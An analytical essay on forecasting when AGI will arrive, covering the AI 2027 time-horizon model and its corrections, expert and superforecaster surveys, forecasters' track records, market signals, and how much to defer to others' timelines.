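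The simpler of the model's two versions extends METR's trend in time horizons at 80% success. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives its main inputs, including a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, where every doubling takes the same time, and 45% to *superexponential* growth, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave the other 10% to doublings that get slower. They also guessed how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, and how much AI would speed up AI research before then.

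The choice of curve has a very large effect. The table below starts from 15 minutes in April 2025, with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, and leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Each doubling takes | Work-year horizon (2,000 hours) | Career-long horizon (80,000 hours) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the one before | February 2030 | February 2032 | Never |
| 5% less time | November 2028 | October 2029 | October 2032 |
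| 10% less time | January 2028 | June 2028 | January 2029 |

If every doubling takes equally long, requiring a career-long horizon instead of a work-year one delays the forecast superhuman coder by two years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is only five months, because the doubling times add up to a finite total, 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The required horizon was the most important guess in a simple extrapolation, but here it largely matters less than the guess about whether, and how much, doublings speed up.

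### Why doublings might get faster

Lifland's main argument for the superexponential curve is that AI will eventually be better than people at coding tasks of every length, and its horizon will then be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings must speed up at some point.

He also argues that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones. An AI has to learn many separate pieces of knowledge to go from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, but to go from thousand-year tasks to two-thousand-year tasks it mostly has to get a little better at planning and noticing its mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thinks that anyone who can reliably sustain an effort for a year has solved most of what makes a ten-year effort difficult.

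Both arguments are plausible, but they only support a general shape for the growth curve and don't establish a date. Lifland accepts that growth could conceivably stay close to exponential until shortly before AI overtakes people at everything. To find out how fast the doublings should speed up, he estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be before looking at what his estimates implied for the model. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%.

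Daniel Filan, who was interviewing Lifland, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data just as well and get an infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland answered that forecasts will unavoidably depend on people's intuitions until forecasters roughly agree on how to extrapolate some trend. That is a large concession, because the superexponential curve was one of the main reasons the model gave such early dates.

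### What titotal found

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and published a critique showing, among other things, that its forecasts hardly depended on how good AI was at the start. Lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, with the other inputs unchanged, adds 36 doublings but delays a career-long horizon by only about six months on the superexponential curve. According to Mowshowitz, the model still gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025 with this starting point.

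The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because if doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, they must have been harder when it was less capable. This is a good answer, and under that rule, going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years, with the first doubling alone taking 16 years. Mowshowitz agreed that the test exposed a flaw, but thought it did little harm to forecasts that start from AI's actual horizon. The test does show how much depended on the 4.5 months and the 10%. The 10% was an intuitive choice, and the original model used it in every superexponential run. Mowshowitz agreed with titotal that the model should have allowed for more uncertainty about its inputs, but pointed out that this makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones.

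Titotal also ran the model backwards to see what it implied about the past. The model includes a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, which was about 1.1 in early 2025 and, in Lifland's estimate, reaches 8.5 once there is a superhuman coder. In the backward run, the multiplier fell below 1 a few years before 2025, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. The cause was a coding mistake that made the multiplier 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Correcting it moved the median forecast about nine months later.

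Titotal also fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's measurements about equally well. For 2030, one projected an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves can fit the same data. It defended its own curve with the two conceptual arguments, and said it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Both sides therefore think the data leave the question open, and they disagree about how much a conceptual argument can add.

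Titotal concluded that one of the group's original arguments for superexponential growth was actually a reason to expect slower growth, and Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project both accepted this. The group had argued that faster growth was more likely because the delay between finishing a model and releasing it was shrinking. But a shrinking delay makes past progress look faster than it was. Suppose a company finishes two models a year apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one month. The release dates are then only six months apart, so progress looks twice as fast as it was.

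The remaining problems were about presentation. The model's second version began by forecasting when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the date. Someone who had already explored the code admits in the essay *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* to having missed this. The AI Futures Project says its write-up gave the adjusted estimates and a reason for adjusting them but should have been clearer.

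The graph of rising horizons on the *AI 2027* website didn't come from the model either. It was a simplified illustration with a bug of its own, and two of the scenario's authors had used it to argue that METR's new measurements supported their forecast. The group apologised for the bug but noted that the curve rose faster during 2025 than the model's typical run, so the new measurements would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines if compared with the model itself. That may be true, but readers were still judging the forecast by how well the data fitted a curve that the model hadn't produced.

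With Lifland's inputs, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together moved the model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project describes revisions of this size as normal in such a young field, and it is right that 30% was still a serious possibility. But the corrections nearly doubled the time to the median, which had been only 28 months away when the group published it.

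### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project then built a new model. With median inputs, the old one put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential, and the new one puts it in December 2031. The group attributes the five years to four changes:

- about two years to a smaller boost from AI doing research;
- about one year to new estimates of other inputs, mostly those that govern horizon growth;
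- about one year to slower growth in computing power and staff;
- about one year to counting the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

The first change came partly from the mistake titotal had found and partly from a second mistake. In the old model, if AI made research twice as productive, algorithms would improve twice as fast for as long as that lasted. But research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Lifland gives the example of an AI that could speed up today's research a million times but would make very little progress if algorithms were already almost as efficient as they could ever be.

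Only about seven months of the five-year change came from new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than the group had expected. Most of the rest came from rethinking how the parts of the problem fit together. This is a reason to take the modelling seriously, since it exposed errors that intuition had not. But if the forecast can move by several years when the facts have barely changed, the facts don't constrain it very tightly, which is a reason to distrust any one version of the model.

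The new model also forecasts the easier milestone of an automated coder. With Lifland's inputs, its median was late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for possible shortages of training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo, who uses different inputs, kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions. He gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

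Kokotajlo also tested how much his forecast depends on the shape of the curve. When he replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and kept his other inputs the same, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to four months, to match the recent trend, the forecast became 2030. He wasn't sure the other inputs should stay the same, because changing the curve may also mean changing the horizon that an automated coder requires. He said the required horizon might be one month or a hundred years.

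### From automated coding to AGI

An automated coder is not AGI, so the group needs a second calculation to estimate how long the remaining steps to AGI will take. In the *AI 2027* model, the forecasters estimated how many years people would need for each step without AI's help, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, a step that takes people three years takes about seven months at five times the speed. Lifland considers the human-only estimates the weakest part, because it is hard even to know what to ask experts.

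The new model focuses on what the group calls *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Suppose each tenfold gain in software efficiency requires 10ᵝ times as much accumulated research, and improves AI's taste enough to multiply research effort by 10ᴹ. If M is greater than β, AI improves its own software faster and faster, even without more chips. If M is smaller, each round of improvement takes longer than the last, unless more computing power or better coding makes up the difference.

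The group estimates β from the history of AI progress. For M, it surveyed people about how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, and looked at how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to outstanding human performance in other fields. With the median inputs, better taste alone does not produce acceleration, and each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster. That figure reflects the group's uncertainty about M and β and is not an observed frequency. Kokotajlo trusts this part of the model less than the part that forecasts the automated coder.

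### The medians since then

In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project attributes this partly to switching to METR's enlarged set of tasks. The new tasks show a steeper trend, so some of the change may come from the switch in tasks rather than from faster progress. Later in 2026 the group said its timelines had shortened slightly again, and that better evidence and modelling had made it somewhat more confident.

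| Date of forecast | Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* horizon model, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| Later in 2025 | Same model after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | New model, Lifland's inputs | Automated coder | Late 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland's own view | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's own view | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
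| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's own view | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

The first two rows are for a harder milestone than the others, so the table understates how much later the forecasts became during 2025.

The group has also compared the *AI 2027* scenario with actual events. It first estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months, until early 2028, and at 75% it would take 31 months, until late 2027. The dates from this simple rescaling are earlier than Kokotajlo's own forecast for an easier milestone.

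The grade is respectable for such a detailed story, and most people expected less progress than there was. But it covers only the scenario's account of 2025, when people still did most of the research. The predictions of a superhuman coder and the explosion that follows depend on how strongly AI speeds up AI research, and a good grade for 2025 is only weak evidence about that.

### What the calculation adds to the guesses

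A forecasting model can be useful even if nobody can measure its inputs, because forecasters have to write down their guesses and other people can then dispute a particular number. For example, Filan could ask Lifland about the date of the infinite horizon because the model contained one. Filan would have had much less to ask about if Lifland had only said "2027 feels plausible".

A model can also reveal a conflict between forecasters' beliefs and the assumptions in their calculations. Lifland believed that AI had sped up research slightly in the past, but because of the bug, the code implied that it had once slowed research down. Running the model backwards exposed the conflict without any new facts about AI. The AI Futures Project says it would have found the bug if it had run this check before publication.

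Perhaps most usefully, a model shows which guesses matter. Someone who believes that horizons grow exponentially should work hard to estimate what horizon an automated coder needs. That estimate hardly matters if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and it would be better to examine why the figure is 10% and not 5%. Kokotajlo's tests led him to want better studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, because he would feel more comfortable extrapolating that trend than picking a threshold on METR's chart. Filan, who then worked at METR, told Lifland that METR was still trying to measure the speedup but no longer really could, because nobody wants to give up using AI.

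A model can't create evidence. If a forecaster doesn't know whether doubling times shorten by 5% or 10%, ten thousand simulations will show what follows from that uncertainty but won't reduce it. Splitting one big guess into ten small ones can help if the errors are independent, because guesses that are too high will tend to offset those that are too low. When the same few people make all ten guesses, the errors probably lean the same way. A person who is generally too optimistic about AI will tend to choose a low threshold, a short doubling time and a large research speed-up, and the model will combine them into a date that is much too early.

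For the same reason, agreement between models can be weaker evidence than it seems. The AI Futures Project also extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about \$20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach \$100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo gives this forecast some weight, and it uses different data from METR's horizons. But both forecasts assume that very rapid growth will continue, so a slump in AI investment could make both wrong.

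Modelling has repeatedly moved the AI Futures Project's members away from their intuitions. This is some evidence that they don't simply adjust the model until it gives the date they already believe, which would be easy with this many free inputs. In December 2025 Kokotajlo still felt that an automated coder could not be more than five years away, and he was uneasy that the model put so much probability on later dates. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

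### Should forecasters publish such models?

The AI Futures Project argues that people who have to make decisions will rely on some view of timelines anyway, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Publishing the model lets readers see the reasons for a forecast and lets other researchers build on it. The model also produces predictions about the next year or two, such as AI time horizons and programmers' productivity, which people can check long before AGI arrives. Mowshowitz adds that, under the same scrutiny, most statements about the future of AI would fail much sooner than this model did.

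Titotal thinks that people should not base life decisions on a model unless it has a strong conceptual justification or has passed tests against existing data, and that the model behind *AI 2027* met neither condition. Readers who see data, graphs and code may assume that the forecast is a rigorous extrapolation. Titotal also doubts that turning vague beliefs about AI into precise yearly forecasts does any good, and expects it to make people overconfident. A video about *AI 2027* had millions of views, and very few of its viewers can have known that the forecast depended on a figure of 10% chosen by intuition.

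The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as proof that such work should go through traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered that a stranger had read the code, found errors and got them corrected, which is what peer review is for. He has a point, and the AI Futures Project had offered to pay people who found mistakes. But titotal had planned to ignore the model and critiqued it only because it had become popular. A less famous model with the same errors might never have been checked so closely, and most of the audience for *AI 2027* had already seen the uncorrected version.

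On balance, the case for publishing is stronger. An unexplained "2027" from the same people would have had much the same influence, and nobody could have found the nine-month error in it. That is a reason to show the calculation, but titotal's complaint is mostly about how much confidence it seemed to deserve. The AI Futures Project has since added a notice to the original forecast that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". A more informative notice would list the guessed inputs and how many years the median moves when each one changes.

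## How much should you defer to experts and forecasters?

Few people can judge whether each doubling of AI's time horizon will take 5% or 10% less time than the last, so most take their timeline from someone who seems to know more. Deferring in this way means moving your probabilities towards other people's because of who they are rather than the reasons they give. Whether you should defer depends mostly on how well those people have forecast AI before and whether they reached their views independently.

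### What the surveys found

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues the year before. It analysed 1,580 responses but did not publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents estimated when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2042 and of the second by 2098. The survey defines both by what would be feasible, not by what employers adopt, and excludes work where being human is itself an advantage,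 such as sitting on a jury.

Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks, yet it is 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations think about specific jobs before they answer, including one they expect to be among the last to be automated. It is easier to imagine what might stop a machine from being a surgeon than what might stop it from doing "every task". The 2023 survey had a similar gap, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, so the gap is not limited to one sample. Many respondents probably have no settled forecast and answer based on what they think of when they read the question.

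The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same experts and superforecasters every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results for April and May 2026, when at least 264 of them took part. They estimated the chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

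People often shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", but the dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. Without that condition, the chance by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%, and the chance by 2039 is about 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (Combining medians like this is approximate.)

The question is also about the panel's future opinion, so stubborn panelists could delay the date. In late 2025 the institute reworded a report after critics noticed that the report presented answers to another question of this kind as ordinary probabilities. A footnote in the institute's 2026 summary adds to the confusion by defining AGI as AI that outperforms the *top* human, not the top tenth of professionals, on most non-physical work. The same experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. Some of them apparently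 expect AI to transform the world before most of the panel would call it AGI.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. Within five years, its average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five, as Ord points out in his essay for Forethought. In July 2026 the site's forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900.

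The forecast date for weakly general AI is later than it was in 2025, even though AI has advanced quickly since then. The definition may be the reason. A single system has to pass a particular kind of Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and also do well on school mathematics and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with limited practice. The forecasting question stays open until somebody demonstrates all of this, and AI companies have little reason to do so. The harder milestone requires a robot to assemble a model car, so it tests physical as well as cognitive ability.

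The most recent poll is a small one that the website Cybernews ran in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the answers of its 103 researchers. About 22% think AGI already exists, 24% expect it within two years, and 19% expect it in three to five. Yet 52% think it needs a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must think both that AGI will be here within five years and that it needs a breakthrough. Some researchers therefore don't treat the need for a breakthrough as a reason to expect AGI late.

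| Who | When | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers (same survey) | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters (same panel) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
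| Metaculus users (about 1,800) | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users (about 1,900) | July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI researchers (103) | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | In three to five years |

### How well have forecasters done?

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor reputation, partly because of a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They collected 95 such predictions and found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that this second conclusion came from an error in the analysis, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their paper is still a good reason to distrust predictions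 of about twenty years, but it doesn't show that experts know no more than other people.

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade each other over four months, according to Hadshar. One question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached gold-medal level there in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Both groups were badly surprised, though the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely.

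The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel has had the same problem. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which the institute published in 2026, concluded from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons show how this can happen. In April 2026, the best model's horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR reported a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original trend. If the horizon doubled every four months instead, it would pass six hours by December.

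The same experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. The median expert gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. That is only 1.2 doublings beyond 3.4 hours, so after 2026 each doubling would have to take two to three years instead of seven months. Some experts may have doubted that METR would still be able to measure such long horizons. Otherwise, they seem to have based the short forecast on the trend and the long one on general caution.

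AI progress in mathematics also surprised experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 6% a year. OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations less than a year after the report.

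Forecasts about AI can be too high as well as too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares an earlier set of forecasts with what happened in 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue, but it overestimated public attention to AI.

### Does accuracy about benchmarks carry over to AGI?

The forecasters who were about right on benchmarks in 2025 also had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. AI Futures Project itself calls it naive to infer from this that 2030 is about right too. Someone with a median of 2045 could have predicted the same benchmark scores. A forecast can help decide between two views only if they imply different results, and on many near-term results they don't. For example, AlphaEvolve surprised neither Demski nor Benson-Tilsen.

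The same caution applies to the panel's mistakes. If experts had assumed that everything would go half as fast as it does, correcting for that would shrink the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 to 12 and move their median to 2038. But an expert may have chosen 2050 because they think AI lacks some ability that benchmarks don't measure, and fast progress on benchmarks gives that expert much less reason to change the date. Superforecasters did worse than experts on the Olympiad question but now give a slightly earlier date for AGI, which shows how loosely the two forecasts are connected.

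Survey forecasts of high-level machine intelligence have repeatedly moved earlier, which is another reason to expect it sooner than the surveys suggest. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date went from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042 in later surveys. Forecasters who expect to give an earlier date next year should already be giving one now, because a forecast should reflect everything they expect to learn. The last of these surveys was also nearly two years old when AI Impacts published it, and AI had improved a great deal in the meantime.

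But revisions don't always go in the same direction. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved later, and so did the AI Futures Project's forecasts during 2025. By November 2026 the project had published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references. It would be reasonable to move the expert panel's dates several years earlier because of its record, but moving them to 2030 would need some other argument.

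### Who has reasons to lean which way?

Company leaders have given much earlier dates than the panel. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the boldest claims are made "with at least one eye on marketing". A chief executive who says AGI is two years away can attract investors and staff more easily than one who says it will arrive in 2050. But leaders also see unreleased models months before outsiders do, which may be why Todd found them only a little too optimistic about the near term. Nobody has been able to check their longer-range predictions, which matter most to investors.

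People who find the case for early AGI convincing are more likely to join an AI safety organisation or spend months building a forecasting model than people who find it weak, who will usually do something else. Because of this selection effect, the most detailed forecasts would come mostly from people with short timelines even if the evidence were evenly balanced.

General surveys avoid much of this, but many of their respondents haven't thought hard about the question. Grace reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that only 10.3% of its 2023 respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. Training better image-recognition systems doesn't teach researchers when AI could run a company. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds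 people to survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. They may know a lot about how AI will affect the economy without following what the newest models can do.

AI Impacts tries to prevent people with strong opinions from dominating its survey. It pays respondents, and the invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress". It also looked for differences between those who answered and those who did not. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and tended to give earlier dates, so the published date may be slightly too late. Grace still says readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

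Social pressure can work in either direction, since a researcher may seem gullible for having short timelines in a university department, or complacent for having long ones at an AI safety organisation. Benson-Tilsen says he has talked to more than five funders about enhancing human intelligence, and all of them told him it didn't matter because timelines are short. An applicant who needs their money has a reason not to argue. We have no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out, so it's better to ask which of them applies to a particular forecaster.

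### What can markets reveal?

People who answer surveys lose nothing if they are wrong, but investors lose money. If they expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer more to attract their savings. A standard formula in economics expresses this as

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate they expect for consumption and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If γ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, the interest rate rises by eight percentage points. A 20% chance of 10% growth adds about 1.5 points. Expecting a catastrophe would also raise rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

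Ordinary long-term interest rates are therefore some evidence that investors as a group don't expect either outcome soon. High rates are much harder to interpret, because government borrowing or the cost of building data centres can also raise them. The formula also only lets us infer what investors believe, and most of them have probably never tried to forecast AGI. Those who have may be relying on the same forecasters as everyone else.

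Share prices are even weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Investors may value an AI company highly because they expect its products to be profitable, whether or not those products ever amount to AGI. If AGI arrived, competitors, governments or customers might get most of the benefit instead of shareholders. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't profit from being right, so their opinion will hardly affect the price.

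### Disagreeing with a peer

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at reasoning about it. Suppose two friends are splitting a restaurant bill equally, and one calculates that each owes \$43 while the other gets \$45. If they have been right equally often in the past, neither has a good reason to trust their own figure more. According to the *equal weight view*, the same is true whenever peers disagree, so each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own.

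On this view, Demski, who ended at 30% for AGI by 2030, and Benson-Tilsen, who gave about 1%, should both have moved to about 15%. (If they averaged the logarithms of their odds instead, they would get 6%, so equal weight doesn't even determine a single answer.)

But unlike the friends in the restaurant, people who predict when AGI will arrive have no record on the question and no way to check their answers yet. So people judge whether someone is a peer partly by how sensible that person's views on AI sound. Benson-Tilsen, for example, could have taken any estimate above 50% as a sign that the person giving it was not his peer. Anyone who reasons this way will never have to change their mind. It would be fairer to judge people by their knowledge of AI, their record on shorter-term questions and whether they can explain the opposing case, regardless of their conclusion.

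Another objection is that one of the two may have reasoned better, in which case splitting the difference makes that person's view worse. This is true, but it doesn't help much during the disagreement, since both sides will usually believe they reasoned better. A stronger form of the objection is that once someone understands all the reasons on both sides, it shouldn't matter who holds which view. *Epistemic deference*, a short note on the subject, makes this point and adds that anyone who knew the full story would already be an expert. With AI timelines, no one is in that position. Even after weeks of debate, Benson-Tilsen had reasons he couldn't put into words, and Demski couldn't tell how good they were.

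The note also distinguishes averaging many people's views from picking one person to trust. Someone who adopts Kokotajlo's dates wholesale is deciding to ignore Erdil, Ord and the expert panel, even though it may feel modest.

### Is it better to defer or to investigate?

*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong essay from March 2026, sets out the usual case for deferring. No one has time to investigate every important question, experts have information that others lack, and combined forecasts tend to beat individual ones. People who know little about a subject are also bad at noticing errors in their own reasoning. The usual case for thinking for oneself is that the experts disagree, that the field is too new for anyone to have proven their expertise, and that expert consensus has sometimes been badly wrong.

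The essayist had half-seriously considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it and planning a career around the result. If the six forecasters are equally credible, averaging their distributions makes more sense, because the die discards five of the six views. But the essayist's main objection to deferring is that "there exists no neutral deferring". Choosing whom to defer to means deciding what to value, such as superforecasters' general accuracy or company leaders' inside information. Deciding which matters more requires thinking about AI, so deference can't replace that thinking entirely.

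The author recommends deliberate deference over blind deference, and a real understanding of the arguments over either, partly because someone who has only copied a date can't tell how new evidence should change it. If a new model triples METR's time horizon, a person who adopted "2035" from an expert has to wait for the expert to interpret the result.

*The problem of graceful deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) is about the harm deference can do to a whole group. In 2016, when people asked Benson-Tilsen why he was working on decision theory, he gave a long argument about how it might help make AI safe. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He thinks many people deferred to Yudkowsky in this way, and that as a group they put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not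 to build AGI. He believes something similar is happening with timelines. Most work on reducing AI risk now assumes that AGI is less than a decade away, and he thinks this consensus is overconfident and less real than it looks.

Benson-Tilsen thinks people can keep deferring but should say when they do. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that people planning careers in AI safety could have studied Yudkowsky's strategy themselves. Dai had thought at the time that several of Yudkowsky's judgements were obviously mistaken. Benson-Tilsen answered that becoming an expert on even one of these questions could take a whole career, and that he had often urged newcomers to defer less.

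How much to defer depends on what the timeline is for. Dai's point is a good one for people whose work depends heavily on the date, such as someone deciding whether to start a ten-year research programme. They can spend a few weeks learning why Kokotajlo and Ord disagree. A doctor or town councillor who only wants to know whether AI could matter in the next decade can reasonably average several groups' estimates without investigating further.

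### One opinion that looks like many

Someone who defers to a group also needs to know how many independent opinions it contains. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (October 2022), Sam Clarke suspected that most people who talked about their timelines had not worked them out for themselves. They might all be treating one another's views as independent when those views came from the same ten or so people.

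Whether experts reached their views independently can make a large difference to how much you should update. Suppose you give AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, and then a researcher who has studied the question tells you it is likely. If you would be three times as likely to hear this if AGI does arrive by then than if it doesn't, your odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and your probability from 10% to 25%. Now suppose three researchers tell you this. If they reached their views separately, your odds become 27:9, which is a probability of 75%. But if two of them are repeating what the third told them, you have only one piece of evidence, and your probability should still be 25%.

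Deference becomes circular when someone defers to people who got their opinion from her. A researcher hears friends give the same AI timeline as hers, doesn't realise that they got it from her, and becomes more confident in it. She tells them so, and they become more confident too, without anyone having lied or learned anything new about AI.

Clarke then surveyed readers of two online forums about whom they deferred to on AI timelines, and 91 responded. They most often named Ajeya Cotra and themselves. The answers were more varied than Clarke had expected, but some of the people named probably relied on others in turn. One reader said that hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had strongly influenced even what felt like a personal view.

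Even partly shared errors severely limit how much accuracy a crowd can add. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand forecasts is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones. AI researchers read the same papers, try the same models and see the same charts, so a correlation that high would not be surprising. A survey of 1,580 people can therefore give a precise estimate of what AI researchers think without giving a precise estimate of when AGI will arrive.

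Chatbots now repeat other people's opinions too. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. When AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models' answers varied even less. The question was about risk, not dates, but the same pattern would matter for dates as well.

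About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo published polls and other human writing. A person who asks five chatbots about AGI may therefore get the same opinion from all of them. If researchers consult chatbots before they fill in the next survey, old survey results could influence the new ones.

### Stating a view before and after deference

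A simple remedy is to report your probability both before and after adjusting for other people's opinions, as *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen's sequel to his essay, recommends. For example, someone might say, "From the arguments I've read, I'd put AGI by 2030 at 15%. Kokotajlo has thought about it far longer and is well above that, so I plan on 25%." A listener who has already taken Kokotajlo's view into account can use the 15%, whereas using the 25% would count his view twice.

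The equal weight view is also less harmful if people act on the average but still tell others what they thought before averaging. If Demski and Benson-Tilsen had both moved to 15% and reported only that, anyone who asked them would have thought they agreed, when their original estimates differed thirtyfold. One commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought goes further and mainly gives probabilities close to the view they held before deferring, to avoid starting a chain of deference.

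Someone with no view of their own can name the person they trust. *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests that they send critics to that person instead of inventing arguments they don't rely on. They should also say what would make them stop trusting that person. For example, someone who took their dates from the *AI 2027* model could have said that a serious mistake in its code would make them reconsider. When titotal found one, they would have known to reconsider without having to follow the mathematics.

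No one who has followed the debate for years can fully separate their own view from what they have heard, so the first number will always contain some deference, as it did for the reader who could still recognise Cotra's and Kokotajlo's influence. The number can still be useful if the speaker leaves out the adjustments they know about, because a listener would otherwise count those twice.

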